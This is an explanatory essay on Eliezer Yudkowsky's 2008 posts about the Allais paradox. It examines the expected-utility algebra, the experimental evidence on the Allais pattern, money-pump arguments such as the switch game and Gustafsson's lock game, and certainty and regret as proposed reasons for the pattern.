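# Yudkowsky's "Zut Allais!" and "Allais Malaise": money pumps and the Allais paradox

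## The three posts and the Allais paradox

The Allais paradox is a problem in decision theory, the study of how people choose, and ought to choose, when outcomes are uncertain. The French economist Maurice Allais devised it in 1952. It consists of two choices between gambles, and many people choose in ways that together violate expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Economists and philosophers have argued ever since about whether these choices are irrational or the theory is wrong.

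Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, defended expected utility theory in three posts on the blog Overcoming Bias on 19, 20 and 21 January 2008. In *The Allais Paradox* (2008), he presented his own version of the gambles, showed that the popular answers contradict each other under expected utility, and described a game in which someone who holds both preferences pays two cents for nothing. Many commenters defended the popular answers, often by assigning a value to certainty itself. In *Zut Allais!* (2008), Yudkowsky admitted that he had not expected this response, repeated the exploitation argument at greater length, and added a rule for choosing consistently. Some readers still thought he was calling a preference for safe money irrational, so in *Allais Malaise* (2008) he restated his claim in its narrowest form, that either choice can be sensible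 alone and only the combination is at fault.

### The gambles and the contradiction

The four gambles are these:

- 1A: $24,000 for certain.
- 1B: a 33/34 chance of $27,000, otherwise nothing.
- 2A: a 34% chance of $24,000, otherwise nothing.
- 2B: a 33% chance of $27,000, otherwise nothing.

Most people, Yudkowsky reports, prefer 1A to 1B and also prefer 2B to 2A. That pair of preferences is the Allais pattern.

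Utility is a number that stands for how much a person values an outcome. U($24,000) is the utility of winning the $24,000 prize. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum, over its outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability, and a person who follows the theory picks the gamble with the higher expected utility. Utility need not rise in proportion to money, since a second million may matter far less to someone than the first.

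The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern basis in the 1940s by deriving it from a few axioms about preference. The relevant axiom here is independence: someone who prefers X to Y should prefer a chance p of X (otherwise Z) to the same chance of Y (otherwise Z). Let X be 1A, Y be 1B, Z be nothing and p be 34%. A 34% chance of playing 1A is a 34% chance of $24,000, which is 2A, and a 34% chance of playing 1B is a 33% chance of $27,000, which is 2B. So anyone who prefers 1A to 1B should prefer 2A to 2B.

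This use of the axiom assumes that people regard a two-stage gamble as equivalent to a one-stage gamble with the same overall odds. Mongin (2019) points out in *The Allais paradox*, a historical study, that experiments showing the Allais pattern cannot reveal whether subjects reject independence, this assumption, or both.

The contradiction also follows from expected utility directly, with no mention of stages. Preferring 1A to 1B means:

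U($24,000) > 33/34 U($27,000) + 1/34 U($0)

Multiply both sides by 0.34:

0.34 U($24,000) > 0.33 U($27,000) + 0.01 U($0)

Add 0.66 U($0) to both sides:

0.66 U($0) + 0.34 U($24,000) > 0.67 U($0) + 0.33 U($27,000)

The left side is now the expected utility of 2A, and the right side is that of 2B. The Allais pattern requires the opposite inequality. No step relied on any fact about U, so the result holds for rich and poor alike, and no account of the value of money can justify the pattern. PK, a commenter on *Allais Malaise* who had doubted the argument the day before, worked through the same steps and sighed at having rediscovered the obvious.

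### Risk aversion and the 33-units rule

This criticism is compatible with caution. Gamble 1B pays about $26,200 on average, so whoever takes 1A gives up about $2,200 of expected money for safety. Expected utility theory allows that choice, because if each extra dollar matters less than the one before, a sure sum can be better than a gamble with a higher average. In Yudkowsky's example, someone with logarithmic utility prefers an even chance of $26,000 or $24,000 to an even chance of $30,000 or $20,000, though both average $25,000.

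Yudkowsky describes two people whose choices would be coherent. Someone who needs $24,000 for a lifesaving operation, and has little use for another $3,000, should choose 1A and 2A. Someone with a million dollars in the bank should choose 1B and 2B.

Yudkowsky had already compressed this into a rule in *Zut Allais!*. Multiply the inequality for 1A over 1B by 34 and rearrange it:

U($24,000) − U($0) > 33 × [U($27,000) − U($24,000)]

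If this holds, A is the better choice in both cases; if the right side is larger, B is. The inequality for 2A over 2B reduces to the same line, which also shows why the answers must match. To take 1A, a person must be cautious enough to value the last $3,000 at less than a thirty-third of the first $24,000. On average, each dollar of that $3,000 must add less than a quarter of the utility of a dollar in the first $24,000.

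Yudkowsky makes a mistake in applying the rule. He recommends treating utility as the logarithm of a person's total wealth, and says to pick A if $24,000 would double one's assets. For someone who owns $24,000, the left side is ln(48,000) − ln(24,000), or 0.69, and the right side is 33 × [ln(51,000) − ln(48,000)], or 2.00. B is therefore better, and 1B is worth as much to this person as a sure gain of about $25,900. On logarithmic utility, A is better only for someone whose total wealth is below roughly $550. The consistency claim still holds, because whichever side is larger for a given person is larger in both choices.

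### Where the numbers come from

Yudkowsky notes that he altered Allais's example to make the arithmetic easier. His changes affected its structure as well as its numbers. Allais's gambles had prizes in the hundreds of millions of francs. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky tested a scaled-down variant (Problems 1 and 2) and a simpler pair (Problems 3 and 4).

| Version | First choice | Second choice | Step from first to second |
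|---|---|---|---|
| Allais's original (millions of francs) | 100 for certain, or 10% chance of 500, 89% of 100, 1% of nothing | 11% chance of 100, or 10% chance of 500 | Remove an 89% chance of 100 from both options |
| Problems 1 and 2 (Israeli pounds) | 2,400 for certain, or 33% chance of 2,500, 66% of 2,400, 1% of nothing | 34% chance of 2,400, or 33% chance of 2,500 | Remove a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options |
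| Problems 3 and 4 (Israeli pounds) | 3,000 for certain, or 80% chance of 4,000 | 25% chance of 3,000, or 20% chance of 4,000 | Multiply all winning chances by 0.25 |
| The 2008 gambles (dollars) | 24,000 for certain, or 33/34 chance of 27,000 | 34% chance of 24,000, or 33% chance of 27,000 | Multiply all winning chances by 0.34 |

Allais's original and Problems 1 and 2 are common-consequence versions, in which both options in the first choice include the same chance of the same prize, and removing it produces the second choice. Problems 3 and 4 are a common-ratio version, in which the second choice reduces every winning probability in the first by the same factor. Yudkowsky kept the 33% and 34% chances from Problem 2, but he removed the shared 66% chance from Problem 1 and rescaled the rest, which made his gambles a common-ratio version. 2A and 2B are then clearly a 34% chance of playing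 1A and 1B, and his penny game depends on that. However, the best-known survey figures for the 33% and 34% gambles come from a pair with a different first choice.

Of the 72 people who answered Kahneman and Tversky's Problems 1 and 2, 82% took the sure 2,400 in Problem 1, 83% took the 33% chance of 2,500 in Problem 2, and 61% did both. Of the 95 who answered Problems 3 and 4, 80% took the sure 3,000 in Problem 3 and 65% took the 20% chance of 4,000 in Problem 4. The respondents were students and university staff making hypothetical choices, but the sums were large for them, since a typical Israeli family then took home about 3,000 pounds a month.

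If 82% made one choice and 83% the other, at least 65% must have made both, so the printed figure of 61% cannot be right. When Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko tried to reconstruct the individual answers in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, they got minus three people in one category. They suspect a rounding or reporting error. The 61% figure is also high compared with other studies, which is a more serious problem for Yudkowsky's remark that a majority of subjects hold both preferences. According to Mongin, violations of expected utility across five early studies ranged from 27% to 61%, and were mostly between 27% and 42%.

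### How robust the pattern is

Blavatskyy and colleagues collected 9,152 answers to common-consequence versions of the paradox from 83 experiments in 30 published studies, and concluded that the paradox is "a fragile empirical finding". Most answers were consistent with expected utility. When the stakes were hypothetical, the Allais pattern was about three times as common as its reverse (the risky option first, the safer one second). With real money, the reverse was slightly more common.

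The Allais pattern is much more common when the prizes are large. In one laboratory comparison by the economists Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller, 29% of students showed it when the imaginary prizes reached millions of dollars, and 5% when they were small. The pattern is also more common when the middle prize is close to the top one. It tends to reverse when the risky option splits its probability evenly between the top prize and nothing.

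Presentation also has a large effect, which bears on Yudkowsky's argument. The economist John Conlisk gave one group Allais's gambles in the usual form, and 44% showed the Allais pattern while 7% showed the reverse. He gave another group the same gambles broken into steps that separated the shared part from the rest. In that group, 11% showed the Allais pattern and 17% showed the reverse. Many people seem to choose as independence requires once they can see how the two problems are related.

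Yudkowsky used a common-ratio version of the paradox. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, re-examined 143 experimental designs of this kind, with 14,909 observations, and again found that the result depends on the design. The effect is more likely when the scaling factor is low and when the middle prize is close to the top prize, as Yudkowsky's $24,000 and $27,000 are.

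People often answer the same question differently on different occasions, and in a common-ratio version this alone can produce the Allais pattern. Suppose someone obeys expected utility but makes random errors. Scaling the probabilities by 0.34 shrinks the gap in expected utility between A and B to 0.34 of its former size. If the errors stay as large as before, the second choice moves closer to 50/50. If the errors follow a bell curve whose standard deviation equals the original gap in A's favour, this person picks 1A 84% of the time but 2A only 63%. If the two errors are also independent, the Allais pattern appears in 31% of trials and its reverse in 10%, even though the person's underlying preferences are consistent. Such errors would not produce the same imbalance in a common-consequence version, because removing a shared chance leaves the gap unchanged.

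McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid the problem by asking for valuations instead of choices, for example what sure sum would be exactly as good as a given gamble. They found no systematic common-ratio preference among 900 online participants.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, object that valuations can mislead as well, and propose a stricter test of choices. Simple noise can move a person's choices toward 50% but should not move them past it. So they count an effect only when the safer option gets at least half the choices in the first problem and less than half in the second. Of the 143 designs, 41% pass this test and 7% show the reverse. Under a looser test, which requires only that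 the safer option lose popularity, 79% show the effect. Noise therefore accounts for a good part of the older evidence, but probably not all of it. Problems 3 and 4 pass easily, with support for the safer option falling from 80% to 35%. Some mixtures of steady and erratic choosers would also flip the majority, even if everyone obeyed expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid answer that a test that allowed for every such mixture would almost never detect a real violation, and in their simulations it detected 3 in 10,000.

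In McGranaghan's team's experiments, however, the strict test finds the effect and its reverse equally often, at 10% each. Much of the difference comes from the choice of numbers. Older studies mostly used a sure prize worth between 75% and 100% of the gamble's average payout, where choosing between the two options is hard. Yudkowsky's 1A is in that range, at 92% of the average payout of 1B. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, have since mapped both effects over many more combinations of prizes and odds, and report regularities that none of the leading alternatives to expected utility fits.

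The clash between choices and valuations also doesn't settle which of them to trust. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two methods can disagree even when the underlying preferences are stable. Its estimates also suggest that people look more cautious in choices than in valuations when the options are a sure sum and a simple win-or-nothing gamble. Options 1A and 1B have this form.

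The Allais pattern seems to be real for some people and some gambles, but far from universal. This doesn't undermine Yudkowsky's claim about anyone who holds both preferences, however many people that is, but his confidence that "most people" hold them is harder to defend.

### What Allais was arguing

Allais published the paradox as a thought experiment. Yudkowsky mistakenly describes it as a conflict that an experiment exposed in 1953, after which Allais defended the subjects. Allais did send a questionnaire to about a hundred people in 1952, but he didn't release the results until 1979, when he reported that 46% had violated expected utility on the paradox. Rigorous experiments began in the 1960s.

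Allais was attacking expected utility as a theory of rational choice. Mongin shows that at a conference in Paris in May 1952, the theory's leading American defenders readily gave up the claim that real people obey it. The economist Paul Samuelson called it "rather insignificant" as an explanation of behaviour but defended it as a standard. Allais too told the meeting that the question was whether a rational man should follow the theory. Outside the sessions, he gave one or more choice problems to the statistician Leonard Savage, one of the theory's chief architects, whose answers violated it.

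Allais argued that a prudent person who fully understands probability might choose the sure 100 million francs in the first problem and the 10% chance of 500 million in the second. One reason he gave was the appeal of certainty. Another was that the chances in a gamble complement one another, so nobody should judge them in isolation. On this view, the value of an 11% chance of 100 million depends on whether the other 89% also pays 100 million or pays nothing, which directly contradicts independence. Mongin finds both a modest conclusion in Allais's text, that rationality permits departures from expected utility, and a bolder one, that it sometimes requires them.

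The algebra alone does little to answer an opponent like this. It proves that the Allais pattern violates expected utility, which Allais had set out to show. A defender of the theory needs a further reason why a rational person should care about the violation, and the obvious place to look is what happens to that person over a series of choices. Samuelson offered an early argument of this kind in Paris, which Allais dismissed as irrelevant. In Yudkowsky's version, the person pays pennies to switch between gambles.

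## The money-pump argument and its premises

A money pump is a series of offers that leads someone who follows their own preferences to pay for what they could have kept for free. The one in *The Allais Paradox* uses a switch with two settings, A and B. At noon, Yudkowsky rolls a hundred-sided die. If it shows more than 34, the game ends and the player wins nothing. Otherwise, he checks the switch at 12:05. If it is set to A, he pays the player $24,000. If it is set to B, he rolls a 34-sided die and pays $27,000 unless it shows 34, in which case he pays nothing.

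Before noon, setting A therefore amounts to 2A and setting B to 2B. The switch starts at A, so a player with the Allais pattern pays a penny to move it to B. If the die then comes up 12, the player faces the choice between 1A and 1B, and pays a second penny to move the switch back to A.

The player loses one cent if the game ends at noon, which happens 66% of the time, and two cents if it goes on, so the average loss is 1.34 cents. Paying these pennies never changes what the player wins. When the die shows more than 34, the position of the switch makes no difference, and when it shows 34 or less, the switch is at A at 12:05, where it would have been if nobody had touched it.

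One reader joked that for $24,000 Yudkowsky could have the two cents, but a player who leaves the switch alone gets the same $24,000. Another compared the pennies to insurance premiums, which people don't regret paying in a year when they stay healthy. But insurance pays out in some years, while the player gains nothing from these two payments however the dice land.

### Pumps that go round in circles

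*Zut Allais!* presents the switch game alongside two exploits that work differently. Yudkowsky credits one to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In this exploit, someone prefers being in Oakland to San Francisco, San Jose to Oakland, and San Francisco to San Jose. This person pays for three taxi rides, ends up back in the same city, and is willing to repeat the trip. The exploit depends on circular preferences and doesn't involve chance.

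The other exploit relies on people who choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students pairs of bets with equal or similar average payouts. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose a bet from each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the safer bet about half the time, but 73% of the students put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it downward enough.

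An exploiter can sell such a person the riskier bet at the price they named, swap it for the safer bet they would rather play, buy the safer bet back at its lower price, and repeat. Yudkowsky quotes an interview in which a researcher tries this on an unrepentant subject. He introduces it by saying that gamblers in Las Vegas played such bets for real money and that a researcher talked to them afterward, so a reader would assume the subject was a casino gambler.

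The man in the Lichtenstein and Slovic transcript is a college student, and his two bets match a pair from the third experiment in their 1971 paper, in which 14 students played for money. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reports a later study at the Four Queens Casino, where a professional dealer ran the game. When the bets were favourable, players who had chosen the safer one priced the riskier one higher in 185 of 229 cases, or 81%. The report on the casino study describes no interviews like the one in the transcript.

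Yudkowsky also shortened the exchange in a way that makes the student look more stubborn. The student had chosen a 35/36 chance of 400 points over an 11/36 chance of 1,600, but priced the first bet at 400 and the second at 550. One turn of the pump leaves him 149 points down, and he laughs about it. In the full transcript, he then concedes that his answers are inconsistent and says he may change something. But he can't find a change he believes in, because cutting the 550 to 399 would only make him "look rational", and he would still be happier playing the safer bet.

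Of the 11 students in these interviews, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused. The money-pump argument evidently persuades some people. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that rough methods of pricing save effort, and that situations outside the laboratory aren't usually set up to exploit them.

### One play or many

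The taxi rides and the bets can repeat without end because the victim finishes each round where it began. The switch game can't repeat in this way because nobody can undo the die roll. IdolRevolver, a commenter on *Zut Allais!*, objected that a scheme that works only once isn't much of a money pump. To run it again, Yudkowsky would have to take away the certainty of $24,000, and the player would resist that. Another commenter, billswift, said that the original question asked for two separate choices and that joining them into one scheme creates a different situation.

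Gray_Area, commenting on the first post, argued that the pump depends on repetition. According to Gray_Area, people asked to make the original choices a million times would rightly go for the highest average winnings, but averages are the wrong guide to a single try. A reader of the third post raised the objection again and complained that Yudkowsky had never answered it.

Gray_Area's prediction about repeated play has some support. *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* cites several experiments in which people chose the option with the higher average payoff more often when they would play many times, and one with conflicting results. But the switch game is played only once, and repeating it would increase the loss. The player sees a single roll of the hundred-sided die, wins at most one prize, and is certain to end up a cent or two worse off than if they had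 done nothing.

Playing only once can be a good reason for caution, but another reader replied that such caution favours 2A as well as 1A. GreedyAlgorithm, a commenter on the second post, added that no one faces exactly the same gamble twice. Life is a long series of different gambles, and it is hard to see why a rule should suit thirty similar bets but not thirty dissimilar ones.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's definition in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) helps with billswift's point. A money-pump argument for a requirement of rationality has to describe a possible situation in which people who break that requirement, but are otherwise rational, pay for something they already had. They must also know from the start every choice they will face. One payment is enough, and the situation need not actually occur. The argument is aimed at the preferences, which a person would bring to the joint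 scheme as well as to the separate choices.

The money-pump argument relies on the assumption that someone with a strict preference would pay some small amount to satisfy it. Gustafsson argues that anyone who prefers X to Y must prefer it by some margin, so there is a price, perhaps less than a penny, at which they would still rather pay for X than have Y.

### Looking ahead

Gustafsson's definition also exposes a weakness in the switch game. The player treats each offer as if it were the only one, which decision theorists call myopic choice. Constant2, a commenter on the first post, saw no reason to choose this way. Knowing they would pay to return to A after the die roll, Constant2 would leave the switch at A from the start and save the pennies.

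This is sophisticated choice, in which people predict their own later choices and allow for them. They usually do this by backward induction, working out what they would do at the last choice and then treating that as fixed when considering the one before. Yudkowsky had asked whether someone who knew the whole sequence in advance would want to pay twice. Constant2 could answer no and keep both preferences. People with cyclic preferences can also avoid the simplest pump by looking ahead, as Gustafsson concedes.

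A small change to the game makes the sophisticated player exploitable. The switch now starts at B. Before noon, the player can pay a penny to lock it there. If they don't, and the game continues past noon, they can move it to A for free.

A sophisticated player with the Allais pattern reasons backward. They prefer 1A to 1B, so they know they would move an unlocked switch to A after noon. Leaving it unlocked therefore amounts to taking 2A. Locking it gives them 2B minus a penny, which they prefer to 2A, so they pay to lock it. But they could have had 2B for free by leaving the switch alone both before and after noon. Their foresight leads them to end up a penny poorer than they needed to be, however the dice land.

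Gustafsson's main argument for independence has the same form. Suppose someone prefers X to Y, but prefers a gamble that gives Y with probability p and Z otherwise to one that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. They start with the gamble on Y. They know that if it yields Y, they will be offered X in exchange and will accept. To prevent that trade, they swap their gamble at the start for a slightly worse version of it.

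The lock works for common-ratio gambles like Yudkowsky's. For Allais's original gambles, Gustafsson needs a more elaborate pump. With his prizes of $1 million and $5 million, it can run as follows:

1. The player holds a ticket that depends on a coin toss. Heads gives an 11% chance of $1 million. Tails gives the risky option from the first problem, with its 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million and 1% chance of nothing.
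2. After the toss, the exploiter will offer a swap for a small charge. On heads, the player can trade up to a 10% chance of $5 million. On tails, they can trade for a sure $1 million. Someone with Allais's preferences accepts either offer.
3. Seen from before the toss, the two swaps together leave the overall chance of each prize exactly as it was, so the charges buy nothing.
4. The player foresees this and pays a smaller fee at the start to cancel the swaps. They end up paying for a ticket they could have kept for free.

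### Keeping to a plan

There is another way out. George Weinberg, also commenting on the first post, would keep to the plan he had made before noon. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and Edward McClennen defended it at length in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. In the lock game, a resolute player decides to leave the switch at B, does so, and pays nothing. The three kinds of player fare differently in the two games:

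| Way of choosing | Original game (switch starts at A) | Lock game (switch starts at B) |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Pays to move it to B and, if the game continues, pays to move it back | Pays nothing and moves it to A after noon |
| Sophisticated | Pays nothing and leaves it at A | Pays a penny to lock it at B |
| Resolute | Pays a penny to move it to B and leaves it there | Pays nothing and leaves it at B |

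Only the resolute player avoids wasting money in both games. The penny in the original game buys a real change, from 2A to 2B. McClennen bases his case on this kind of advantage, arguing that resolute people do better by their own standards than people who must pay to restrain their later selves.

The drawback is that the resolute player has to leave the switch at B after noon, when a sure $24,000 is available and they would prefer 1A to 1B if they were choosing without an earlier plan. This conflicts with decision-tree separability, the principle that what is rational at a point of choice depends only on what can still be reached from it. All the pumps described here rely on that principle.

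The economist Mark Machina objected in a 1989 article that people who reject expected utility have no reason to evaluate the rest of a gamble as if the earlier part had never existed, because a risk they have already run may still matter to them. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, and she would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. Her daughter wins the toss. Her son then points out that she prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat, and asks for another toss. The mother can refuse without contradicting herself, because he has had his chance.

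Gustafsson replies by considering how resolute players could stick to their plan. If they act against their own preference, they are irrational, since that preference should already reflect everything they care about. If adopting the plan changes their preferences, they avoid the money pump by giving up the preferences the argument was meant to criticize. If it leaves them unable to touch the switch, they have in effect a free lock, which the game didn't include. Gustafsson thinks that valuing sticking to the plan for its own sake is irrational too, because the reasons for the plan no longer apply and the opportunity it was meant to protect is a sunk cost.

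Machina's mother can survive this reply. She cares about fairness, and an outcome in which both children had a chance is different from one in which they did not. Once the description of the outcomes includes that difference, her choices fit separability. It is less clear what the Allais chooser could add. Someone who takes 1A for its certainty finds the $24,000 just as certain at 12:01, and the 66% chance of nothing has left no trace except the memory of a risk. (Regret might be a candidate, but that is a separate defence.)

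Someone who agrees with Allais can still answer that they value gambles as wholes and never accepted separability, the premise that the parts can be judged alone. Using that premise against them takes for granted much of what the money pump was meant to prove.

### From consistency to independence

Wei Dai, a programmer who writes on decision theory, wrote in a 2009 comment on the first post that independence implies dynamic consistency, but not the reverse. He added that if an axiom of dynamic consistency replaced independence, the resulting axioms would not imply expected utility theory, and that there are many ways to avoid money pumps without maximising expected utility. He suspected that von Neumann and Morgenstern adopted independence because their mathematics needed it.

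He is right about the logic, but some steps are missing. Suppose someone prefers 1A to 1B. Separability implies that they will want setting A after noon, whatever came before. Dynamic consistency implies that they must also want, before noon, the plan that ends at A. If they regard the two-stage game as equivalent to the one-stage gambles with the same odds, they must then prefer 2A to 2B. Ruling out the Allais pattern requires all three principles, so someone with Allais preferences can keep any two of them. Weinberg gives up separability, while Constant2 gives up dynamic consistency and uses foresight to manage the conflict.

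In the same discussion, Carl Shulman brought up hyperbolic discounters, people who are less impatient about more distant rewards. They might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. A month later they will want the $100 instead, and if they foresee this, they may pay to commit themselves to waiting for the $110, much like the player who locks the switch.

The resemblance has a formal basis. In *Strotz Meets Allais*, Saito corrects an earlier theorem by the economist Yoram Halevy and shows that, within one family of alternatives to expected utility, hyperbolic discounting is equivalent to the common-ratio effect. Intuitively, a reward is certain only if it is immediate, and each further delay scales down the chance of ever receiving it. The comparison supports the view that the Allais pattern creates a conflict between earlier and later selves, at least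 for people who accept separability, but it doesn't show that people should accept separability.

Even if we grant separability, the lock game doesn't establish full independence. It only rules out preferring 1A to 1B while strictly preferring 2B to 2A. xSciFix, a commenter on *Zut Allais!*, preferred 1A to 1B but was indifferent between 2A and 2B. These preferences also violate independence, but someone who holds them wouldn't pay a penny to lock the switch.

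Gustafsson closes the gap with extra premises. If xSciFix prefers 1A to 1B, there must be some sum, say a penny, that could be taken off 1A without changing that preference. A 34% chance of this reduced 1A is plainly worse than 2A, and 2A is as good as 2B, so xSciFix should prefer 2B to a 34% chance of the reduced 1A. They then prefer the reduced 1A to 1B, but prefer a 34% chance of 1B to a 34% chance of the reduced 1A, and the pump works again. The argument assumes that preferences are transitive and respect obvious improvements. Gustafsson defends transitivity with further money pumps.

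### Whether people would pay the first penny

The remaining principle, that the two-stage game is equivalent to 2A and 2B, is a reasonable standard but a poor description of how people choose. Kahneman and Tversky tested it in their Problem 10. The first stage had a 75% chance of ending the game with nothing. The second stage offered either 3,000 pounds for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000, but people had to choose between them before the first stage began. According to EconPort's *An Introduction to Prospect Theory*, 78% chose the sure 3,000. In Problem 4, which has the same overall odds in a single stage, only 35% chose the 3,000 option.

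Kahneman and Tversky called this the isolation effect, people's tendency to ignore what their options have in common and concentrate on the differences. In Yudkowsky's game, both settings include the noon roll. Players who ignore it would see a sure $24,000 on setting A even before noon, so they would leave the switch where it was and never pay the first penny. The same people might well choose 2B over 2A on a questionnaire, though.

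Such players are still inconsistent, but in a different way, because how they value the same odds depends on how the odds are described. An exploiter could charge them a penny to trade 2A for 2B, redescribe 2B as a two-stage game, and charge another penny to move to setting A. If they accepted each new description as an accurate account of what they already held, the exploiter could repeat the cycle many times before anyone rolled a die.

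The economists Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested the steps separately in a 1998 experiment, with each participant making one choice for real money. Their results suggest that a different step fails, because people who had to commit themselves before the first stage chose differently from people who chose after getting through it. Yudkowsky's game was designed to exploit this kind of inconsistency over time, so we can't tell from Problem 10 how many players would pay the first penny.

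## Certainty and regret as reasons for the Allais pattern

Many readers who defended the Allais pattern accepted the algebra but thought it left something out, because people care about more than money. If taking 1A also brings peace of mind or spares someone regret, a formula that counts only dollars misdescribes the choice. Simple arithmetic shows how much the peace of mind or avoided regret would have to be worth to account for the pattern. The switch game also tests whether someone who chooses for these reasons would ever pay the first penny.

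### A bonus for certainty

Brownbat, a commenter on *The Allais Paradox*, added a term to the first inequality:

U($24,000) + U(Certainty) > 33/34 U($27,000) + 1/34 U($0)

The second inequality stays as it was, because neither 2A nor 2B offers certainty. The two are now compatible if the bonus is large enough. Brownbat thought it had to exceed 1/34 U($27,000), but setting U($0) to 0 and rearranging gives a different bound:

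U(Certainty) > 33/34 U($27,000) − U($24,000)

If utility is linear in dollars, the bonus must be worth more than about $2,206, the average winnings a person gives up by taking 1A. Brownbat's bound is only $794, and a bonus of that size would leave 1B ahead.

Yudkowsky replied that utilities attach to outcomes, and a probability of 1 is not an outcome, so it makes no sense to assign it a utility. Nick Tarleton, another commenter, answered that Brownbat had probably meant the feeling of certainty. A feeling is part of an outcome, and people often pay for pleasant ones, so Yudkowsky's objection defeats only the literal reading. Yudkowsky's better reply concerns the size of the bonus. He replaces the $24,000 with 24,000 lives and asks who would sacrifice one life to move the switch and another to move it back.

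The arithmetic supports Yudkowsky. Suppose each life counts equally, which is easier to accept than the same assumption about dollars. Choosing to save 24,000 people for certain over a 33/34 chance of saving 27,000 then gives up 2,206 lives on average. Someone who makes that choice and also takes 2B must value reassurance at more than 2,206 lives. Few people would defend that, though paying $2,206 for reassurance about money is easier to defend. In *Allais Malaise*, Yudkowsky accepts that if feeling good about a decision matters most to someone, any decision that feels good is the right one.

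Brownbat, who had not meant to defend the pattern, then argued against adding a bonus for certainty. If people keep choosing this way as the prizes grow, the bonus must grow without limit. With linear utility, prizes a thousand times larger would need a bonus of $2.2 million. Brownbat found it implausible that anyone values certainty above all else, and asked whether a person would give their life to be certain of the outcome of a coin flip.

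Choices about losses are also evidence against a general preference for certainty. In their Problem 3′, Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 people to choose between losing 3,000 pounds for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble loses more on average, yet 92% preferred it. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that certainty makes gains more attractive and losses more unpleasant.

What counts as a gain depends on the starting point, which is a problem for a defender who could say that only a secure gain is reassuring. According to Yudkowsky, people usually take a sure $400 over an 80% chance of $500 and a 20% chance of $300. If they first imagine being $500 richer, they usually prefer a 20% chance of losing $200 to a sure loss of $100, although the final sums are the same as before. Tarleton pointed out that the two versions reach the same sums through different events, but added that he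 didn't care about this difference himself.

Someone who does value the feeling has no reason to pay the first penny in the switch game. If the die lets the game continue and the switch is at A, they will have both the $24,000 and the reassurance. Counting both in advance, they should leave the switch at A if the bonus exceeds $2,206, the same condition under which they prefer 1A.

### Regret

Tarleton suggested a more specific explanation in a comment on the first post. Someone who takes 1B and loses knows that 1A would have paid, whereas after losing on 2B they can tell themselves and others that they would probably have lost anyway. Another reader dreaded having to explain losing $24,000 on a gamble.

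Gamble 1B leads to this regret only once in 34 times. With linear utility, the regret would have to be as bad as losing more than $75,000, over three times the missed prize, to outweigh the gamble's average gain of $2,206. A curved utility function makes the figure less extreme. For someone who owns $24,000 and has logarithmic utility, the regret would have to be about as bad as losing $17,500 of that money.

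One commenter on *The Allais Paradox* answered a similar point about stress by saying that a person who is certain they chose well shouldn't feel stressed when they lose. The reply applies even better to regret, which usually includes the thought of having made a mistake. If 1B is the better gamble apart from the regret, an unlucky roll doesn't show that taking it was a mistake. Still, people who know they will feel terrible anyway have a reason to take that into account.

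David Bell and, independently, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden built formal theories of regret in 1982. In Loomes and Sugden's version, a person compares two options under each way the dice could fall and gives large differences more than proportional weight. As an illustration, suppose the weight is the square of the difference in thousands of dollars. If 1B loses, 1A is better by 24, which counts as 576. If 1B wins, it is better by 3, which counts as 9. Multiplying each weight by its probability gives these totals:

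| Choice | Total in favour of A | Total in favour of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1A or 1B | 16.9 | 8.7 |
| 2A or 2B, each with its own die | 131.2 | 159.8 |
| 2A or 2B, both on one die | 5.8 | 3.0 |

The first two rows produce the Allais pattern. In the third row, both gambles use the same roll of a hundred-sided die, with 2A paying on 1 to 34 and 2B paying on 1 to 33. Someone who took 2B and saw a 34 would know that 2A would have paid. In this version, the preference for 2B disappears. Tarleton's explanation therefore depends on whether the loser finds out what the other gamble would have paid, which the original question doesn't specify.

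The switch game settles this because both settings use the same first die roll. A player who gets past the noon roll with the switch at B and then loses knows that setting A would have paid $24,000. A player who anticipates this regret leaves the switch at A and keeps both pennies.

A different exploit works on this player. Suppose they hold a ticket for 2B. According to the third row, they will pay a penny to swap it for a ticket for 2A on the same die. According to the second row, they will then pay another penny to swap 2A for a version of 2B with its own die. Finally, the exploiter offers to swap this ticket for the original 2B ticket, and the player accepts because the two have the same odds and prize. The player now holds the ticket they started with and has lost two cents before anyone has rolled a die. This works only if they judge each swap by itself, but it shows that regret can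 produce circular preferences. Loomes and Sugden accepted that their theory had this consequence and denied that such preferences were irrational.

### How finely to describe an outcome

Another way to handle regret is to keep expected utility theory and describe the outcomes more fully. Losing with 1B then gives "nothing, and regret", while losing with 2B gives just "nothing". The algebra against the Allais pattern works for any shape of U, but it assumes that U($0) is the same in both choices. If the two losses are different outcomes, the contradiction disappears. Tarleton made much the same point when he said that calling the pattern irrational needs the caveat "if utility is solely a function of money".

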